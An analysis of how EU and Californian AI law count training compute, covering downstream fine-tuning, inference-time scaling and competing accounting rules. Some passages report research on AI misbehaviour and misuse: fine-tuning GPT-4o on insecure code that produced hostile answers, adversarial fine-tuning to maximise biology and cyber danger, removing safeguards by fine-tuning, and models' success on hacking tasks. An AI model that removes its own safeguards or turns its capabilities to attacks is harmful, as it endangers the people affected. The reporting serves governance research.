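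If a company cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fallback threshold applies. This is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

| Test applied to a model with 37 billion active parameters | Operations | Tokens of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidelines, fixed line | 3 × 10^21 | 14 billion |
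| Fallback, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 150 billion |
| One third of 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| Fallback, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 15 trillion |

The fallback creates a stricter test for a company modifying a model when the original developer keeps its training compute secret. DeepSeek published enough for anyone to estimate its compute, so the fallback would not apply. Had it published nothing, a company modifying its model could have become a provider after one thirty-third as much training. If the owner of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations kept that figure secret, the threshold for a modifier would fall from 6.7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

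Which compute counts also depends on the model. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, they use the cumulative count, which includes compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a company generates 10 trillion tokens with DeepSeek-V3 and fine-tunes the model on the best 2 trillion, generation takes 7.4 × 10^23 operations and training takes 4.4 × 10^23. The total exceeds a third of the original compute, but training alone does not. On the natural reading of the guidelines, only training counts in this case.

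If the original model has no systemic risk, a modifier that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and summarise that data. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

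The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. But the guidelines call this threshold only indicative and require case-by-case assessment, so a modification that uses less compute but has a drastic effect could in principle qualify. They also say that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and describe it as mainly forward-looking.

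The European Commission does not appear to have revised the rule in 2026. Its web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, presents the July 2025 text as the basis for enforcement. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office, its department for general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

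### Responsibility along a chain of modifiers

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines do not specify whether a company must add its successive modifications together, or who is responsible for a modification below the one-third threshold.

On the first gap, Orrick advises companies to keep a running total, since the Act and the guidelines refer to cumulative compute and a model's whole lifecycle. That works when one company makes several updates, but it is less clear what happens when different companies each start from the previous one's weights. If each compares only its own compute with that of the model it received, four companies that each add slightly less than a third could take a model from 3.3 × 10^24 operations to more than 10^25, the European threshold for systemic risk, without any of them meeting the criterion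 for becoming a provider. That would take about 32 trillion tokens of further training on DeepSeek-V3, so it is unlikely. A model that starts just under the threshold could cross it with a much smaller modification. For example, adding 4 × 10^23 operations to a model of 9.7 × 10^24, an increase of only 4 per cent, would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25.

As for the second gap, Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for small modifications, even those made by others. However, a modifier that sells the model under its own name or trademark can become the provider under general EU product rules. Otherwise, the original provider must keep its documentation up to date, but the Act does not require modifiers to tell it anything. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require customers to report any fine-tuning, secure audit rights and recover fines caused by customers'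 changes.

Such contracts suit a company that sells access to a closed model. They are awkward for open-weight models, because a provider that restricts modification can lose the Act's open-source exemptions. The guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions in a licence, but a provider cannot practically track every downloaded copy.

In a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the examples, but the model's owner runs the training and keeps the weights. The guidelines suggest that whichever of them controls the weights may count as the modifier. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists a stricter option for such cases, a law requiring the original developer to block fine-tuning above a set amount of compute. The owner of a service could do this easily because it already meters the customer's use.

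### Two readings of California's law

California's SB 53 counts compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treats the total as cumulative. The statute is less clear about whether the two are combined when one company does the original run and another does the fine-tuning. Curl (2025) describes the consequences of each interpretation in the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*.

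If the original developer's compute counts toward the total of a company that fine-tunes its model, a business far from AI research could become a frontier developer. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service and the model's total exceeded 10^26 operations, Airbnb might fall under the law, and its revenue would subject it to the heaviest duties. Airbnb might not know it was covered, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used. If the original compute does not count, companies whose whole business is AI, such as the programming tool Cursor, the legal assistant Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI, could build near-frontier products on open weights with little oversight.

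Curl thinks the statute seems to favour accumulation. The definition of a frontier model supports this reading, but the separate definition of a frontier developer weighs against it. That definition, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, covers someone who trains such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. If Airbnb fine-tuned a model with 100 billion active parameters on a billion tokens, it would use 6 × 10^20 operations, or 0.0006 per cent of the threshold. On an ordinary reading, Airbnb would have a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

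This reading makes Airbnb much less likely to be covered, but it widens the other gap. Suppose one company releases an open-weight model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 10^25 more. The resulting model counts as a frontier model because its total is 1.05 × 10^26, yet neither company has used 10^26 operations on it. A court could avoid this by treating the second company as having "used" the compute that trained the weights it downloaded, but Airbnb would then be covered again.

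As a compromise, Curl proposes counting all the compute used to train a model, including the original developer's, but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This definition would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb, and Cursor could no longer avoid coverage by starting from someone else's weights. Curl expects the Department of Technology to make the change, but the department can only recommend it to the legislature, in a report due by 1 January 2027 and each year after that.

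The proposal does well on some of the factors that the statute requires the department to consider and badly on others. It fits the instruction that the term should apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". But the department must also aim for simple definitions that a company can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. "Substantial" would need a numerical threshold, perhaps a share of revenue or research spending, and few companies publish either figure for AI alone. The company would also still need to know the original model's compute, so the proposal doesn't solve the problem of Alibaba not disclosing it.

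Another weakness is that the test depends on the kind of company, regardless of how much it modified the model. A start-up with ten employees that sells only AI products would become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a frontier open-weight model for an afternoon, while a bank or a retailer could add 3 × 10^25 operations to the same model and stay outside the definition. Combining Curl's test with a minimum size of modification would exclude the start-up, but it would also exclude Cursor again if its fine-tuning were modest.

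### SB 1047's separate threshold

California's legislature had already included a minimum of this kind in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then became a developer with its own duties. Below that minimum, the fine-tuned model was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's safety duties extended to it.

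This settled who was responsible for a modification below the threshold, which the European guidelines leave open. The bill had no rule for adding successive modifications together. Its threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was 30 per cent of the minimum compute for an original model to be covered, which is close to the European one-third rule. But the threshold stayed fixed as models grew, so a model trained with 10^27 operations would have reached it with a modification that used 3 per cent of the original compute.

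Open-weight developers disliked the other half of the arrangement, which made them responsible for changes that other people made to their models. SB 53 dropped both the fine-tuning threshold and the concept of a derivative, so it is again unclear in California who is responsible for a modified model.

### How much a small modification can change

The effect of fine-tuning can depend far more on the choice of training data than on the quantity. This weakens the case for a threshold of one third of the original compute, which would be sensible if the effect grew steadily with the amount of fine-tuning.

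In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At the chips' full speed, that would be about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.7 to 50 per cent, or from eight to 15 of the 30 questions. Much of this ability was probably present in the original model, and the examples taught it to reason at greater length. The ability's origin matters little to a regulator, because users of the modified model have it either way.

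Small modifications can also make a model behave badly. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025; published in *Nature* in January 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave practically none. The questions were chosen to bring out the effect, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. If each example had 500 tokens, the dataset would contain 3 million tokens, and one pass through it on a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take less than a millionth of the compute that the one-third rule requires.

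The capability that a modifier can add with little compute seems limited. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model fell short of o3, OpenAI's closed model, in both fields. OpenAI had an interest in this result, which covers only one base model. Still, it suggests that fine-tuning mostly brings out or redirects capabilities from pretraining and the first developer's post-training. A weak model is therefore unlikely to become a frontier one this way, and the danger from fine-tuning grows with the strength of the base model.

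Compute is therefore a reasonable measure of how much new training a company has done, which is largely what the Commission's transparency duties concern. A company that trains on 5 trillion new tokens, for example, has a lot of data to document. But compute is a poor measure of whether the model has become more dangerous. Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because a threshold low enough to cover a modification like Betley's would also cover almost every harmless one.

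Two alternatives are based on the change itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a framework that would treat a modified model as new if its behaviour has changed enough, measured directly or through proxies. The Joint Research Centre published a study of this approach in the same collection as the compute study by Erben and colleagues. Hacker and Holweg instead classify modifications by type. They would count major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback and removing the model's safeguards as substantial, and minor fine-tuning, new instructions to the model and giving it documents to consult as insubstantial.

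The second approach would catch someone who removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples, which no workable compute threshold can do. But it doesn't specify which fine-tuning counts as minor, and companies would have reason to describe their work that way. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) anticipates such behaviour under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, where a "substantial modification" can likewise shift a provider's duties onto the company that modifies the system. A company might steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that it could argue the change was not substantial. Behavioural testing is harder to evade but costs more, and small firms would have to pay for it each time they fine-tuned a model. A regulator could limit that cost by requiring tests only when the base model is itself above the frontier threshold, since those models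 have the most capability for a small modification to build on.

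## Spending more compute when the model is in use

Fine-tuning improves an existing model's performance by changing its weights. A user can also improve performance without changing the weights by having the model generate more text before it answers. Engineers call this inference-time scaling (inference means running a trained model). The extra computation happens after training, so no training-compute threshold includes it.

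### Methods and their cost

A model in use performs one forward pass for each token it reads or generates, which takes about 2N operations for N active parameters, plus the operations needed for attention (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*).

A reasoning model spends more compute by writing out intermediate steps, checking them and going back when it finds a mistake. Alternatively, it can attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

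1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being correct, 50 independent attempts have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer. The user still has to pick it out. For a computer program, a set of tests may be enough. Otherwise, a second model can score the attempts and choose the best (best-of-N), or the user can take the most common answer (majority voting). Majority voting fails if the model usually makes the same mistake.

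Tree search combines long reasoning with many attempts. The model writes several possible next steps, a grader scores them, and the model continues only from the most promising ones. In a team of agents, several copies of a model divide a long task, use tools such as a web browser, and check one another's work.

*GIM* (2026), a paper on a reasoning benchmark, takes 10^11 active parameters as representative of a frontier model. Each token then requires 2 × 10^11 operations. The table applies this figure to hypothetical cases, with a grader the same size as the model.

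| Use | Tokens generated | Tokens the grader reads | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | None | 1 × 10^14 |
| Long reasoning | 20,000 | None | 4 × 10^15 |
| Tree search: 10 steps, 8 options of 2,000 tokens at each | 160,000 | 160,000 | 6.4 × 10^16 |
| Best of 100 long attempts | 2 million | 2 million | 8 × 10^17 |
| Team of 20 agents, 2 million tokens each | 40 million | None | 8 × 10^18 |

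The team uses 80,000 times as many operations as the short answer, but still less than a ten-millionth of the American threshold.

### Exchanging training compute for compute in use

Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI published early estimates of the trade-off between training and inference compute in 2023. As Pistillo and Villalobos summarise them, using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each request let a developer reach the same performance with about a hundredth of the training compute. Performance usually stopped improving beyond that point. In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute.

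Those estimates predate reasoning models. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining to match o1 on three science and mathematics tests. Part of the gain came from o1's extra training, so the figure does not measure how much pretraining can be replaced by inference alone.

A position paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), cites two later cases. By repeatedly combining its own attempts into better ones, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

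A developer who expects users to make many attempts can also train the model differently. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted this formula to 106 small models:

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Loss here measures how far the model is from solving a task within k attempts, and N and D are again parameters and training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and the other letters are fitted constants. When the compute budget for using the model is fixed, k equals that budget divided by 2N, so a larger model gets fewer attempts. A budget that allows one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters allows ten by a model with 7 billion.

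Under this constraint, the best models were much smaller than they would be under the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, and were trained on far more text. Roberts and colleagues then trained some such models, which did better than conventional ones, even after fine-tuning. But all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and the measure depends on somebody being able to recognise a correct answer.

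A developer could use 10^25 operations to train a model with 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, or one with 50 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. The legal count would be the same for both, but the smaller model could make almost six attempts at a task with the compute the larger one needs for one.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a simplified mathematical model to compare using extra compute for inference with using it for training. In this model, extra inference helps more when the grader is good and the task is easy enough, and its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

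### One model at several budgets

More direct evidence comes from tests that score the same model with different amounts of compute. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, tested six Claude and GPT models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run and up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain between the largest budget that published tests usually allow and the largest in the study.

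| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

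The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual compute budgets were already large. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, which overstates the benefit to a user who cannot tell which submission is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models received feedback on whether their answers were correct and 8.3 points without it.

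On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. Dividing the largest budget among ten separate attempts raised the success rate from 50 to 78 per cent, but only because the best of the ten was counted. The same division added three points on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did better with a single long attempt.

Extra tokens help most in cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the token budget raised a model's success rate by about the same amount. A run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. AISI's later article, *More compute, more capability*, reported that with 2.5 million tokens, the leading models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they achieved the same success rate on tasks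 that take about 14 hours. The number of tokens a task requires grows roughly in line with the time it takes a human, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, so a fixed budget rules out the longest tasks first.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that the performance of seven models on simulated attacks kept improving as they used more tokens, up to 100 million, without levelling off. McFadyen and colleagues found that performance did level off for two of the five models they compared on a 32-step attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further, while the much newer Claude Mythos Preview stopped improving after completing most of the steps.

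AISI explains the differences between subjects by saying that extra compute helps when a model can check its work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit, but helps little when feedback is weak or absent, as in the medical questions. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious about HealthBench, where the limit could also come from the model's knowledge, the automatic grader or the test set-up.

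Running a model with a large compute budget is also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years.

### Why the training count stays the same

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it. One customer allows it 2.5 million tokens per task and another allows 50 million. If the model performs like the leading models in AISI's tests, the first customer can use it for hacking tasks of about two hours and the second for tasks of about fourteen hours. Both customers use the same weights, and the model stays below the American threshold.

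Adding the customer's operations to the training total would make no difference. For a model with 10^11 active parameters, processing 50 million tokens takes at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold. The true figure is lower because an agent's token budget counts the same text again at every step, and the provider can store most of the results from processing that text instead of repeating the computation.

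Adding up the compute from every customer's use would give a large but misleading total. If customers together generated 10^15 tokens, the total would be 2 × 10^26 operations. This figure measures the model's popularity, since answering more requests does not make any single answer better.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute could cover reasoning models unless lawyers stretched it "quite far". The reinforcement learning used to train those models fits the phrase well enough, but the compute used to answer a customer's query is not training compute on any ordinary reading.

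### Ord's argument and the replies

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expected inference scaling to derail governance based on training thresholds. His revised report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), makes the weaker claim that inference scaling could "potentially undermine" those thresholds.

In 2024, companies were reportedly turning to inference because larger pretraining runs were bringing only modest improvements. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. Users could use 100,000 times more on a few important tasks and accept ordinary answers for the rest.

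Several consequences follow for governance:

- If each copy of a new model needs 100 times more inference, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips, which softens the model's immediate impact.
- Stolen or open weights become less valuable to anyone who wants to run the model at scale, because the main cost remains. But a person who needs help with only a few tasks, such as obtaining a chemical weapon, can choose from more models.
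- Companies can spread inference over many smaller data centres, so governments would find it harder to track than a large training run.

Ord does not recommend abandoning thresholds. Models with more training also benefit from more inference compute, and the most capable ones will probably still need a lot of training compute.

The exchange rate in Ord's example is at the favourable end of the 2023 estimates for mathematics and programming, and well beyond the estimates for other tasks. The premise about pretraining has also weakened, because the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since February 2026 than it did before.

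Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the base model still limits what inference can achieve. They acknowledge that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. AISI's results support the objection. Newer models gained more from additional tokens than older ones did, so a weak model tends to fall further behind when both get the same number of extra tokens. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of capability even if the strongest system stays the same.

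Both points can be true, and their importance depends on what a threshold is for. Inference scaling does little to weaken a threshold meant to identify the leading models, but a threshold meant to catch every model that can do a particular dangerous task will miss more of them as large inference budgets become cheaper.

Pistillo and Villalobos raise a second objection, that replacing training with inference may be uneconomic because every request becomes more expensive. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 operations can match one trained with 10^26 by generating 100,000 tokens per answer instead of 10,000. If both have 10^11 active parameters, each answer takes an extra 1.8 × 10^16 operations, and five billion answers use up the compute saved in training. A popular service could reach that number within days or weeks. The objection is much weaker for someone who wants only a few hundred very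 good answers.

### When answers become training data

A developer can also use a lot of inference compute to get better answers than the model would normally give, distil those answers into a new model, and repeat the process with that model.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go. A neural network suggested moves, a search through thousands of positions improved on them, and the network then learned to predict the improved moves. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for the AlphaGo version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. The network alone reached 3,055, the level of a professional player. As of October 2025, Ord knew of no company that had made the full cycle of search and training work for language models, though reports suggested that OpenAI had used o1 to generate training data for o3.

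When a developer trains a new model on an existing model's correct answers, the compute used to generate those answers becomes part of training, where the laws may count it. Suppose a model with 10^11 active parameters writes 1,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens at each of a million problems, which takes 4 × 10^24 operations. The developer keeps one correct attempt per problem and trains a new model of the same size on them, which takes only 1.2 × 10^22 operations.

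Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute, so the EU would count the larger figure, which is 40 per cent of its threshold for systemic risk. The American state laws would also count it if the attempts were part of reinforcement learning, but probably not if the developer had stored them as a dataset beforehand.

If paying customers had requested the same answers and the developer later trained on them, it would be doubtful whether the compute used to generate them counts, even under the European rules. The recital covers activities intended to enhance a model, but the developer would have generated this text to serve its customers. A company with many users could therefore collect training data that took a lot of compute to generate, while adding almost nothing to the compute total that the law counts.

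Ord is also concerned about secrecy. The EU's threshold triggers oversight only when a company places a model on the European market, so it could repeat the cycle many times internally before anyone outside learned of the result. The state laws partly address this by requiring large frontier developers to report on the risks of internal use, but only once a model has passed 10^26 operations.

### Proposals to regulate compute in use

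*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference by how close they are to practical use. For 15 of them, at least one large provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed with five. Even when the technology is ready, each mechanism depends on data that a particular company may not have.

| Proposal | Data it needs | Who holds the data |
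|---|---|---|
| Convert inference into training compute and add it to the count | Operations per request, and an exchange rate for each kind of task | Whoever runs the model has the operations; nobody has reliable exchange rates |
| Set a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length | Training compute and training methods | The developer |
| Test each model at several budgets | Scores at each budget | The developer or an outside tester; for open-weight models, anyone with enough chips |
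| Require reports on heavy use of hosted models | Token counts and account identities | The company that serves the model |
| Monitor rented chips for unusual patterns | Customer identities and chip use | The cloud company |

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. They start from a "compute-optimal" level of inference, which they put at about 10^11 operations for a model trained with 10^24. If the model uses 10^15 operations for inference instead, they treat the excess as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, which brings the total to 10^26.

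The baseline of 10^11 operations is far too low to use in a law. A model trained with 10^24 operations at 20 tokens per parameter has about 90 billion parameters, so it uses roughly 10^11 operations to generate a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would exceed the baseline a thousandfold. A regulator could base the count on a typical answer instead, but it would still depend on how much compute each user allots. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and the developer of an open-weight model would have no way of knowing how much compute its users allot.

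Ord suggests a simpler rule that would keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. Before release, a developer already has all the information needed to apply this rule. But developers now train most leading models to reason at length, so the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them. In January 2025, it would have covered DeepSeek-R1, whose base model took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Ord acknowledges that the rule would lose some of the clarity that makes thresholds useful.

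Testing at several compute budgets addresses the problem more directly. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a model's scores as a curve over compute and state how many attempts and how much feedback they allowed. Goemans and colleagues would define the test by what a person with given resources could get from the model in a given time. Europe has partly adopted this approach. As Ord notes, the code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to account for inference compute, although its safety rules apply only to models that the Act already classifies as posing systemic risk.

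These tests are affordable at modest token budgets but become expensive at large ones. At AISI's average of $10 per run, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its cybersecurity set would cost about $3,600. At the same price per token, a single attempt with a billion tokens would cost $200, and five attempts at every task would cost about $71,000. AISI is trying to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs. Users may also discover better methods after a model's release, so Goemans and colleagues suggest repeating the tests when new techniques appear.

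A reporting duty for companies that serve models would be technically easy to meet. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already count the tokens in each request, separate reasoning tokens from the rest and link requests to accounts. Deciding what they should report is harder. A run of 100 million tokens takes at most 2 × 10^19 operations. A chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second could do that in about 14 hours, which is ordinary usage for a company that uses agents to write software. Goemans and colleagues doubt that dangerous use would stand out by its volume, and suggest inspecting records only when a spike in compute coincides with a warning from an automatic content filter. Even then, a user could divide the work among several accounts, and customers with confidential data may have contracts that prevent inspection.

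Ansari judges none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a state with strong technical capabilities that runs the model itself. The ratings also assume a commercial provider, but when someone downloads open weights and runs them on their own chips, no provider keeps a record of the tokens. Developers of open-weight models have to test them at high budgets before release because they cannot recall the weights afterwards.

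## One training pipeline counted under different rules

Several kinds of computation that a developer performs before releasing a model count toward its training compute under some accounting rules but not others. The same model can therefore be above a threshold under one set of rules and below it under another. None of the rules counts customers' use of the model.

### Four sets of rules

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include an annex on calculating training compute under the AI Act. As a general rule, a provider should count all the compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The annex also answers several questions that recital 111 leaves open. A provider should count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts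 the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used to train a teacher or reward model, test the model, run experiments that its engineers only learn from, or recompute values to save memory.

Because of the last exclusion, recomputation cannot push DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the European threshold, though post-training and private synthetic data still can.

Erben and colleagues, the outside experts who wrote the Joint Research Centre's study, propose a narrower rule for the same Act. They would count computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This includes the computation a model uses to write its attempts during reinforcement learning. It also includes the computation for the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself, where choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took only 10^11. Counting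 only the updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of that computation. The rule would exclude the computation used by a teacher model to write text in advance, because that text can be reused.

Compute counts under the two European texts can differ by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. The guidelines include the training compute of all ten models, which gives 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest of the ten, or 10^25, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

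The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* recommends that AI developers use a common method for counting compute. The method leaves out recomputation and discarded branches, and allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. It treats several networks as one model only if the developer trained them together at least in part. The brief does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or the text that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

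*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* criticises the Forum's exclusions. It would count everything a project uses except existing open resources and work done purely to reduce risks to society.

California's SB 53 covers the counting of training compute in one sentence, which the California Department of Technology reproduces. The sentence gives no measurement method or error margin.

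| Rules | Purpose | Scope | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | Help providers apply the AI Act | All compute that contributes to capabilities, including private synthetic data | Training of teachers and reward models, experiments, evaluations, recomputation, public synthetic data |
| Erben and colleagues | Advise on the same Act | Parameter updates and inputs that depend on the current model | Reusable synthetic data, training of separate helper models, discarded branches |
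| Frontier Model Forum | Make developers' figures comparable | Training of one jointly trained model | Recomputation, discarded branches |
| *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* | Prevent developers from moving compute out of the count | Everything a project uses | Existing open resources, work done only for safety |
| SB 53 | Define a frontier model in law | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | None listed |

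### The pipeline

A hypothetical developer pretrains a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. A teacher model with 500 billion active parameters generated 10 trillion of those tokens, and the developer keeps that text private. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 30 trillion tokens of attempts, a small program scores them with negligible compute, and the developer uses all of them to update the model. Training the teacher took 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

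The last column of the table describes a smaller pipeline, in which both models have a tenth as many active parameters and process the same amount of text.

| Step | Calculation | Operations | Running total | Running total, smaller pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 200 billion × 40 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 6 × 200 billion × 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
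| Writing the attempts | 2 × 200 billion × 30 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Writing the teacher's text | 2 × 500 billion × 10 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^26 | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 500 billion × 50 trillion | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.56 × 10^26 | 2.56 × 10^25 |

The larger model crosses the American threshold of 10^26 only if the count includes the compute used to generate the teacher's text, which is less than a tenth of the total at that point. The smaller model crosses the European threshold of 10^25 when the same step is counted. The next table applies every set of rules to the larger pipeline, although only SB 53 has legal force at 10^26.

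| Rules | Total | Above 10^26? | Other possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes | 9.6 × 10^25 if the teacher's text is public |
| Erben and colleagues | 9.6 × 10^25 | No | 8.4 × 10^25 if the developer may leave out the attempts as a minor item |
| Frontier Model Forum | 8.4 or 9.6 × 10^25 | No | Depends on whether writing the attempts is part of training |
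| *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* | 2.56 × 10^26 | Yes | 1.06 × 10^26 if the teacher was an existing open model |
| SB 53 | Probably 9.6 × 10^25 | Probably not | 1.06 × 10^26 or more if other computation counts |

Under the Commission's guidelines, the result depends on whether the teacher's text is public. If the developer of the smaller model published the 10 trillion tokens before training, the model would be the same, but its total would fall from 1.06 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply. Publishing the text would help competitors, so a developer would be reluctant to do it, but the guidelines set no date by which the text has to be public.

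The doubt in Erben and colleagues' framework comes from an allowance for small items. A developer need not track in detail operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. Writing the attempts takes 12.5 per cent of the 9.6 × 10^25 operations, so it could fall within the allowance. The study does not make clear whether a developer that skips the detailed tracking also leaves those operations out of its total. The allowance can also cover training that improves a model's performance. One preference-training stage raised the average test score of Tülu 405B, an open model, from 58.2 to 61.2, but the study estimates that it took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the model's total.

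The Forum's brief appeared before reinforcement learning took a large share of training compute, which may be why it doesn't mention the attempts. Its rule about jointly trained models suggests, but does not state, that a separate teacher's work isn't counted.

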